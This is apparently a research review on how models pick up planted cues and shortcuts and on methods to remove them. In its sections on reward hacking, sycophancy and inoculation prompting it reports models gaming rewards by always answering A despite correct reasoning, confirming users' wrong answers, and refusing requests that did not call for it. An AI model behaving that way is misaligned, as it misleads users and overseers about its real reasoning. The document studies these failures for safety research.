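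### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects its later goals. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of the agents further with a different object. They tested each of the 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

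The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one over the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewards.

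Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The two studies used different networks, objects and image sizes, and neither tested which difference matters. Brown and Young also found large differences between individual features: the cross shape had the most influence and the colour black the least. Whether colour or shape has more influence may therefore depend on which colours and shapes a researcher compares, and 102 trials with one pair of objects cannot establish a general preference for colour.

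Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a target, and the values of more noticeable features rise faster.

Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and shape receives 80% of every increase. Training on a blue cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "blue" a value of 0.2. If the agent then trains on a red cross, its shape already gives it a value of 0.8, so only 0.2 is left to add. "Cross" rises to 0.96 and "red" to 0.04, while "blue" stays at 0.2. The model then predicts that the agent will prefer a blue ring to a red one, although its most recent training rewarded red. The researchers also observed in their agents that old values persisted and that a feature shared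 by two training stages held back the learning of new values.

The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared across all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. When fitted to agents trained in one stage, the model could predict the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

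Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single type of network and at most two stages. Their model assumes that features contribute independently to an object's value. This suits coloured shapes but not keys and chests, because a key's usefulness depends on how many chests are left.

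## Planting cues in the training of language models

Brown and Young's agents could carry over a goal from at most one earlier stage of training. Language models carry over much more, because they are first pretrained to predict words across an enormous amount of text, which gives them internal features for grammar, sentiment, arithmetic and much else. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model for a particular task using a smaller dataset. When researchers plant a cue in that dataset, the model seldom has to learn the cue or the core feature from scratch, so fine-tuning mostly selects which existing features will control its answers.

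The outcome therefore depends on both the pretraining data and the planted cue, as it did for the image networks that learned to tell dogs from cats.

### Learning a feature and learning to prefer it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model that can detect a core feature will also use it. They built 20 sentence-classification tasks by pairing four grammatical core features with five superficial cues. In one task, the core feature was a main verb ending in "-ing" and the cue was the word "the". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has the core feature, while "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, so a model has to identify the main verb, not just the ending.

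The cue and the core feature agreed in all training sentences or conflicted in 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of them. They conflicted in every test sentence, and the test sentences were built from templates that the training data had not used. The researchers pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on different amounts of text and also tested the public version.

| Words of pretraining text | Conflict sentences needed before the core feature began to win |
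|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (public version) | none in some tasks |

Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the features one at a time, with no competing cue. Most models could learn the grammatical features, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with two of the four. Models could therefore represent a core feature with much less pretraining data than they needed to rely on it over a cue.

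The preference also varied with the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even when it matched the label in every training sentence, but they strongly preferred capitalization to grammar. The public version usually ignored the word "the" under the same condition.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of words, because the researchers chose the network's size separately for each amount of text, and the public version was trained on a wider range of sources. The sentences were also artificial. A later dataset, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), consists of real restaurant reviews filtered so that mentions of ambiance always go with positive sentiment.

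### Availability after pretraining

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which feature a model would use. They measured a feature's availability by training a classifier to detect it and counting the bits needed to transmit the feature's values using that classifier. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. The core feature's relative availability is the cue's bit count divided by the core feature's, so it is above 1 when the core feature is easier to detect.

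One task was to recognize grammatical uses of words like "ever", which normally need a negative context. The cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and has the cue. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has the cue but is ungrammatical, so it is a conflict example.

The researchers made 20 datasets of this kind, each with about 2,000 training sentences, and raised the share of conflict examples in steps from 0% to 50%. For each dataset they recorded the lowest share at which a model became almost perfect. Models needed fewer conflict examples when the core feature was more available. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, two widely used language models of the time, and it was negative for all five models tested. When the core feature was the easier one to detect, models tended to use it even without conflict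 examples.

BERT and T5 could learn every core feature when trained on it alone, so inability to learn the features does not explain their failures. Lovering and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may not lead a model to use a feature that pretraining has not made available enough. They did not show that availability causes the model's preference, which would require changing a feature's availability before fine-tuning and checking whether the preference also changes.

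### Reinforcement learning as selection

These experiments used labelled examples, but developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for the text it produces. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test of Lovering and colleagues on GPT-2 using reinforcement learning. In one task, each prompt contained a rating out of ten. The reward favoured positive text for ratings above six and negative text for the rest. The cue was the word "review" before the rating.

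Similarly, as the core feature became harder to detect, the model needed more conflict examples, which had the cue without the core feature, before it stopped following the cue. It needed 1% in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task based on counting spaces. In most tasks, these examples did not reliably teach the model what to do when the core feature appeared without the cue, so it may have learned an exception to the shortcut instead of the intended rule.

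Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, made the idea of selection mathematically exact. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed behaviours, where behaviour *i* has a share *w*ᵢ and earns an average reward *r*ᵢ. Each share depends on an adjustable score *η*ᵢ:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*η*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*η*ⱼ)

Training raises the average reward *r̄* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ by changing the scores, which gives

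d*η*ᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Behaviours that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start grows faster. For example, if both earn a reward of 1 and start with shares of 60% and 10%, while the remaining 30% earns nothing, the average reward is 0.7. The initial updates towards them are then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Under perfect confounding, reinforcement learning therefore increases any lead that pretraining gave one of the two rules.

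In one experiment, researchers taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model with one billion parameters, to play two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model played each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on the same questions labelled B.

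The model could still answer the questions, so training had changed which character it played. But Barzdukas and colleagues had put both characters into the model themselves. Their experiment shows that training can produce such a failure by selecting between characters the model already has, but not how much of ordinary fine-tuning works this way.

### Questions whose answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, planted a cue in reinforcement learning without first teaching the model to exploit it. They turned school-level maths problems into 1,266 four-option multiple-choice training questions, using another model to write wrong answers that reflected common mistakes. In one version of the training data the correct option was always A, while the other version shuffled the same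 options.

Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families were trained using three random seeds. A model earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the required format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. Every reward was accurate. The test consisted of 135 new questions with the correct option in a random position, so always choosing A should score about 25%.

Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled data and chose A about 33% of the time. After training on the always-A data, it scored about 26% and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen models largely kept their high accuracy.

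Solving the problem and choosing A earn the same reward only for a model that solves every problem, although Mishra and colleagues describe the rewards as identical. A model that solves two-thirds of the problems can earn reward on the remaining third by switching to A. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sampled answer is already correct, the correctness reward produces no update. This may partly explain why the larger Qwen models resisted switching to A, although the experiment did not test it. The Llama result shows that an accuracy of around 80% is not enough to prevent the switch.

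### Reasoning that reaches the right answer

The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, so the researchers could check whether the two agreed. When the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a wrong option, they call it reasoning-answer decoupling. One question asked for the difference in price between an $11 juice box and a $9 one. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out $2, which was option D, but answered A, which was $3.

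Two separate checks measured decoupling. One compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. In the other, another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of all test questions that showed decoupling, averaged over the available runs.

| Model | Shuffled training, judge | Always-A training, judge | Always-A training, numeric check | After retraining on shuffled data, judge |
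|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 22.0% | 6.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 9.9% | 28.6% |
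| Gemma 3 4B | 4.4% | 8.9% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

A model that reasoned perfectly but always chose A would show decoupling on about 75% of questions, because A is right on the other quarter. The judge found a rate close to that for Qwen2.5-3B. The numeric check found less than a third as much decoupling in the same model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The judge also found decoupling in 31.1% of Gemma 3 1B's answers after shuffled training, so small models often make this kind of error without a planted cue. The increase from shuffled training to training with the cue is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the rate itself.

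Decoupling allows a single response to contain both the correct solution and the shortcut's answer, so a wrong response can still give evidence of competence, unlike a classifier's wrong label. The coin-game agent similarly showed competence by clearing every obstacle on its way to the wrong place.

The training schedule may have made decoupling more likely. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before the reasoning. The reasoning came first only in the final stage. The models could therefore have learned to choose A during the first two stages, when their choice could not depend on written reasoning. Training with the reasoning first throughout would show how much the schedule matters.

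### Where the habit spreads

Mishra and colleagues also gave the models 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. Always-A training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average share of A answers from 27% to 77%, although none of these subjects had been in the training data. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the share rose from 34% to 82%.

The researchers then asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people (option A) and earning it through honest work (option B). In 50 attempts, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing 84% of the time after always-A training, compared with 4% after shuffled training. This reflected a learned preference for option A's position rather than a change in the model's values, because the model chose killing 0% of the time when the researchers swapped the two options. Most of the larger models chose killing close to 0% of the time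 in both arrangements.

Another 200 training steps on shuffled questions undid the habit unevenly. Qwen2.5-3B's decoupling almost disappeared, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. In two of its runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

The main result, a 41-point drop in Qwen2.5-1.5B's score, is too large to be chance, since a score near 67% on 135 questions has a margin of error of about eight points. The results on other questions are less certain because they come from 50 questions and a single moral choice. The study also used only two cue strengths, 100% and roughly 25%, so it cannot show how many exceptions would have prevented the habit. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

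### Varying the cue's meaning and strength

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cue's meaning affects how readily a model learns to rely on it. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The factual questions came with a cue, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. To test whether the model had learned to use the cue as a shortcut, the researchers added it to maths problems that did not call for a search and measured how much more often the model searched.

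When every factual training question carried the web-index label, the model searched on 0.9% of one set of school maths problems without the label and 40.1% with it. The model could ignore the search results and still solve the problems, so accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, and someone who checked only the final answers would have missed the shortcut.

The same cue strength did not always produce a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues put code-like cues on the maths problems instead, the model hardly ran any more Python on factual questions than it otherwise would have. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its maths accuracy stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the model is learning to use that tool well.

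The study swapped the cues between the two tasks to check whether their wording could explain the difference. Search-like cues on maths problems produced almost no shortcut. Code-like cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 for search-like cues. Both the cue's meaning and the model's progress on the task therefore seem to matter. The effect of meaning fits the selection account, since pretraining has presumably linked web indexes with searching. The effect of progress is less certain, because the study compared only two tasks, which differ in many other ways.

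In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared cue strengths of 10% and 90% across nine datasets and three Llama models. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and DPO and KTO, which also use bad answers. In one maths dataset, the correct solutions contained particular words, such as "number", and raising the cue strength to 90% did not reduce average accuracy with any method. But when the correct answers to questions about a document came only from its later part, accuracy with supervised fine-tuning fell from 43.9% to 32.0%.

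These scores measure reliance on a cue only indirectly. A model that has learned to put a needless date or the word "number" in every answer can still answer correctly, so accuracy can stay stable even when the model relies on the cue. A more direct test would have the model choose between a correct answer without the cue and a wrong answer with it.

### Cues in the prompt's examples

A language model can also learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Researchers can plant a cue in those examples and see which rule the model applies to a new question. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 with examples that fitted two rules at once. According to Cruz and colleagues, GPT-3 tended to treat the labels as referring to a text's sentiment instead of its topic. Adding simple explanations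 to the prompt could change which rule it followed.

Mishra and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues placed the same cue in a prompt, reordering the options in its examples so that the answer was always A. Accuracy on new questions dropped by as much as 36%, and the models wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern. In the training experiment, by contrast, the reasoning often supported the correct answer but the final choice did not match it. This cue can therefore affect the reasoning or only the final choice, so a check for decoupling between the two would miss shortcuts that also change the reasoning.

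Examples in the prompt can also correct a model's reliance on a misleading feature. In one task in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted grades from data that included spurious features. Without examples, longer reasoning made the predictions of every Claude model tested worse, although it helped Qwen3-32B. With a few examples, all the models became more accurate at every length of reasoning, probably because the examples showed which features correlated with the grades, whereas a model without examples had to rely on what seemed plausible.

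### Labels from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from labels produced by a weaker model and sometimes becomes more accurate than it. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. If the weaker model relies on a spurious cue, the stronger model may learn from the labels to rely on it too.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed when the student still improves on the teacher. This depends on the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data, *η*_ℓ, and its share of the unlabelled data given to the student, *η*_u. If the cue matches the label in most examples, the minority group is made up of the examples where the two conflict.

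When the teacher's and student's data contain the same share of conflict examples, the student always outperforms the teacher if it gets enough labels. When the shares differ, the student may fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference, (*η*_u − *η*_ℓ)², grows. If the teacher's data contain 5% conflict examples, the squared difference is 0.0025 when the student's data contain 10%, and about 0.2 when they contain 50%. Balancing only the student's data would help in ordinary training, but here it can hurt the student, because the student then trains on many more of the examples where the teacher's labels are least reliable.

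The proof is for a linear model in which both teacher and student can represent the task perfectly, and the student's features separate the core information from the group information more cleanly than the teacher's do. Experiments on Waterbirds and other image benchmarks also supported the theory. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved results across ten teacher–student pairs, without any group labels. The experiments used images, so they do not show that the same pattern holds when one language model labels text for another.

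### Model size

The evidence on whether larger models resist planted cues is mixed. In the always-A experiment, resistance increased with size among the larger Qwen models, but Llama 3.1-8B collapsed. Among the Llama models, decoupling rose with size, from 11.1% at one billion parameters to 29.1% at eight billion. This rise may reflect better maths ability rather than greater reliance on position, because a model's answer can contradict correct reasoning only if the model can solve the problem.

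Shuieh and colleagues thought larger models might be more robust overall but called their evidence inconclusive. The reason can be seen in their most damaging dataset, which taught models to reply "no answer" to questions about a document.

| Training method | Model size | Accuracy at 10% strength | Accuracy at 90% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3B | 44.2% | 12.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8B | 48.2% | 13.3% |
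| Supervised fine-tuning | 70B | 47.2% | 7.0% |
| KTO | 3B | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| KTO | 8B | 29.7% | 6.9% |
| KTO | 70B | 34.1% | 31.2% |

Of the models tested, the largest lost the most accuracy with supervised fine-tuning and the least with KTO. Researchers who used only one of these methods could have concluded that larger models lose more accuracy or that they lose less, depending on the method.

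The effect of model size is also hard to isolate, because larger models tend to have more pretraining and make fewer mistakes. Warstadt and colleagues found that more pretraining made models more likely to rely on the core feature over the spurious one, and fewer mistakes leave less reward to gain from a shortcut. A fair test would compare models of different sizes with the same pretraining data, on questions that are equally hard for each model.

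Increasing the size of reward models, which score other models' answers, appears to have a limited benefit. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports tests of reward models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that judged answers about images. The largest was the most accurate overall, but all three did badly on some kinds of new data. A method designed to reduce their reliance on shortcuts raised average accuracy on new data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively.

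Frontier models can also pick up cues that nobody planted. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 models all sometimes applied a learned behaviour, such as refusing or contradicting the user, to requests that did not call for it.

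## Removing planted cues from language models

Retraining on shuffled options weakened the habit of always answering A, but this requires data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. Developers often don't have such data, so researchers have looked for remedies that work without it. These differ most in how much the developer has to know about the cue beforehand.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

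Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves the instruction out after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model has less to learn from examples of the behaviour if the instruction already makes the model behave this way.

They tested the idea by having Llama 3 8B rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using the ambiance cue mentioned earlier. In training, reviews with the cue always had a 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link. The inoculation instruction was a statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews. Over at least ten runs, the best wording of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue.

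A second dataset contained 1,000 maths examples in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether it was right. The user was always right, so "agree with the user" and "check the answer" fit the training data equally well. Gemma 2B learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and then work through the problem. After training, it also confirmed many wrong answers.

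The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced only the praise, not the agreement. The instruction therefore has to target the specific behaviour to be reduced, and even then small differences in wording matter.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of why the method works:

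change in the behaviour = *k*(*D* − *P*)

*D* is how often the training data show the behaviour, *P* is how often the instruction produces it before training, and *k* is how much of the learned change remains once the instruction is removed. Suppose a model initially confirms 10% of wrong answers, training moves it towards 90%, and *k* is 1. Training without an instruction adds 80 points. If an instruction already raises the rate to 70%, training adds 20 points, so the model ends at 30% without the instruction.

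This suggests that instructions can be chosen with little compute by measuring how strongly each candidate produces the behaviour in the untrained model. The correlation between that strength and how well the instruction worked was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews but only 0.57 for the maths data, where three instructions produced a lot of agreement but worked poorly. These correlations include neutral and irrelevant instructions, so they partly reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant ones. In the maths data, the test was more reliable for ruling instructions out, since no instruction that failed to increase agreement worked.

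The model also predicts that if the instruction produces a wanted trait along with the unwanted one, training will teach less of both. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training kept GPT-4.1 mini from becoming more playful but also from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

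### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation makes the behaviour depend on the prompt, so a similar prompt can bring it back. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated review model at test time that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment, it relied on the cue more. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. After inoculation with one particular prompt, none did so by default, but the rate was 90% when that prompt was used again.

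A prompt can trigger the behaviour without matching the wording of the inoculation prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that even prompts that negate the inoculation prompt can do so. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the best predictor of the behaviour's return is how closely a prompt's effect on the model's internal state resembles that of the training prompts, which predicted it better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in one model family.

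The problem matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent the problem by replacing the English instruction with a new token (a unit of text) that users cannot type. They taught the model the token's meaning before fine-tuning and deleted the token afterwards. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, a model trained using ordinary inoculation with clean examples mixed in gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English instruction was typed, compared with 0.1% for a model trained with the token.

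The token did not work on the maths data, and ordinary inoculation gave mixed results there. The table shows how often two larger models confirmed a user's wrong answer.

| Training | Qwen3.6-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 29.8% | 14.9% |
| English instruction, with clean examples | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| Invented token, with clean examples | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The English instruction helped Qwen but made almost no difference to OLMo, which had less of the problem to begin with. The original success with Gemma 2B therefore doesn't carry over reliably to larger models.

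### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt that contains a cue as it would to the same prompt without it. In a typical case, the cue is a user's remark such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on the same data:

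- **BCT** trains the model to give its own cue-free answer when the cue is present.
- **ACT** makes the model's internal activations with the cue match those without it.
- **AttCT** does the same for attention, which controls how much each part of the text influences other parts.
- **RMCT** uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

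The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, always with the cue before the question. For questions a model could answer correctly without a cue, they measured how often a cue suggesting a wrong answer made the model switch to that answer.

| Model and cue | Before training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained cue | 49.0% | 11.6% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
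| Gemma, five other types of cue | 54.6% | 42.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% | 28.2% |
| Llama, trained cue | 55.5% | 35.0% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama, five other types of cue | 42.1% | 42.1% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |

All four methods reduced reliance on the trained cue but had weaker effects on other cues. RMCT's lead on Gemma is partly misleading, because after training Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours D will look resistant to suggestions of A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for this, RMCT did about as well as BCT on Gemma's other cues, though it kept a clear lead on Llama.

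### Why correct cues matter

Users' suggestions are sometimes right, so an ideal remedy would teach the model to reject wrong suggestions and still benefit from correct ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong without help, suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Training made them follow both kinds less often, by nearly the same amount. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

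Tests that use only wrong cues cannot distinguish a model that ignores every suggestion from one that checks each suggestion and accepts the good ones. Both resist all the wrong cues, so they get the same score. Separating them requires correct cues on questions they would otherwise get wrong. Researchers who also choose training settings by resistance to wrong cues have no reason to prefer the second model.

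The loss isn't surprising, because ignoring the cue fully satisfies the training objective. The cue also named the correct answer in only about 20% of the training questions, which is no better than picking one of four options at random. The models therefore followed the best rule for the data by ignoring it. The result is a problem mainly if developers expect the training to teach models how to judge suggestions in general.

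Using the correct labels to decide what BCT should imitate didn't make it selective either, and mostly weakened the whole effect. Rewarding correct answers directly may be more promising. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Qian Wang and colleagues did this with cues that were right half the time, and the models kept their performance when the cue was right.

### Moving the cue

The effect of consistency training also depended on where the cue appeared. When the trained cue came at the start of the test questions, every method removed at least 80% of the switches to wrong answers. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. Position affected RMCT on Llama the least.

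A cue near the end might be stronger, so the researchers also compared cues that the untrained model followed about equally often in both places. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the switches when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. Training BCT with cues in all four positions made it work on cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for cues at the start.

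The training seems to weaken the cue's influence without removing the pathway that carries it, so a cue in a new position can still affect the answer through that pathway. Earlier work had traced the influence to a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. Gupta and colleagues took the errors that remained after training and reset these heads to the values they had without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

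### When consistency reinforces the behaviour

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as its standard, which is risky if those answers are already bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, from June 2026, tested seven methods on models that had learned one of four kinds of unwanted behaviour. Two of the training sets were the restaurant reviews and a version of the greatest-common-divisor data.

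On the maths data, ACT raised the rate at which models confirmed wrong answers by an average of 18.8 points, and BCT raised it by 10.0. The rate rose in 18 of 20 runs with ACT and 13 of 20 with BCT, though the BCT result could be due to chance. Both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, ACT by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

The paper attributes the difference from earlier, more favourable results to the starting models. Ordinary models usually answer honestly when the prompt contains no cue, so training them to match those answers when the cue is present extends the honest behaviour. The models in this experiment often showed the unwanted behaviour even without the cue, so consistency training copied it. In a separate comparison of methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers, the rate at which base Llama models confirmed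 wrong answers rose by 19.8 points, while the rate for their instruction-tuned versions hardly changed.

For the restaurant reviews, these methods reduced reliance on ambiance in half the runs and increased it in the other half. ACT and BCT had no clear effect either. This suggests that consistency training is a poor way to remove a shortcut a model has already learned. The results aren't directly comparable with those for inoculation, because inoculation acts while the model is learning the cue and consistency training came afterwards.

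### Finding the confounded feature in the weights

A developer who doesn't know what the cue is may still be able to find its effect on the model. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP, which trains the model twice:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small change to each selected weight matrix.
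2. Break each change into separate components and keep the largest. It consists of an input direction *v* that the model responds to and an output direction *u* that it writes to.
3. Discard the first fine-tune and train again. At each step, remove the part of the gradient *g* (the proposed adjustment) that would rebuild this component:

*g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*)*uv*ᵀ

The model keeps whatever it already knew along those directions but cannot easily learn to rely on them more.

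The method assumes that the unwanted feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. It also assumes that the feature's push is much stronger than the task's. If its average push is *a*, the task's is *m*, and the task is spread over *r* directions, then with enough data the match between the largest component and the true feature is at least

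1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*)

where 1 is a perfect match. If the feature's push is four times as strong and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the pushes are equal and the task covers four directions, the guarantee falls to zero.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets. One contained insecure code and another contained bad medical advice. Training on either can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The third contained 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral.

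| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | misaligned answers elsewhere | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | misaligned answers elsewhere | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning finance | right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

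GRASP worked best on code, where it removed the measured misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. On finance, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed just over half of the increase caused by ordinary fine-tuning. GRASP also produced better financial answers than ordinary fine-tuning, but both scored well below the original model's 1.69, so neither method taught the task well.

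The researchers chose datasets that plausibly fit their assumptions. A simple task such as rating reviews might produce the largest component, and GRASP would then suppress the task. The researchers recommend inspecting the component before deciding whether to remove it, so the method still relies on someone recognizing the problem after the first training run.

### Training on ties

Developers also train language models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these pairs to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the model may learn to produce longer answers as well as better ones.

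*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways a model can learn to rely on a spurious feature under a simplified, linear version of DPO. The preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with the core features, so that the model gives it some of the weight they should get. Both are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution doesn't help.

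Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and to pick the "winner" of each by a coin flip. A model that favours the longer response in a tie is wrong half the time, so training pushes it towards indifference. For a single spurious feature that is uncorrelated with quality, the learned weight is approximately

2*μ*/(*βσ*²)

where *μ* is the feature's average advantage in preferred responses, *σ*² is its average squared difference within a pair, and *β* is a DPO setting. Ties add to *σ*² but leave *μ* unchanged. If a developer adds half as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, and they differ as much in the feature, the weight falls by a third.

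In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues, in *Selective Tie Learning*, tested which ties are the most useful. Their synthetic data has a separate control for each source of correlation. Every response has a hidden quality *q*, and its spurious features depend on

*g* = *aq* + √(1 − *a*²) *z*

where *z* is random noise. The setting *a* determines how closely the spurious features follow quality, and the square root keeps their overall spread constant. A second setting, *t*, determines how strongly the remaining variation in the spurious features is correlated with that in the core features. Both settings are 1 in training, 0 in a clean test and −1 in a reversed test. Because these tests change the two settings together, their scores do not show how well ties remove each source separately.

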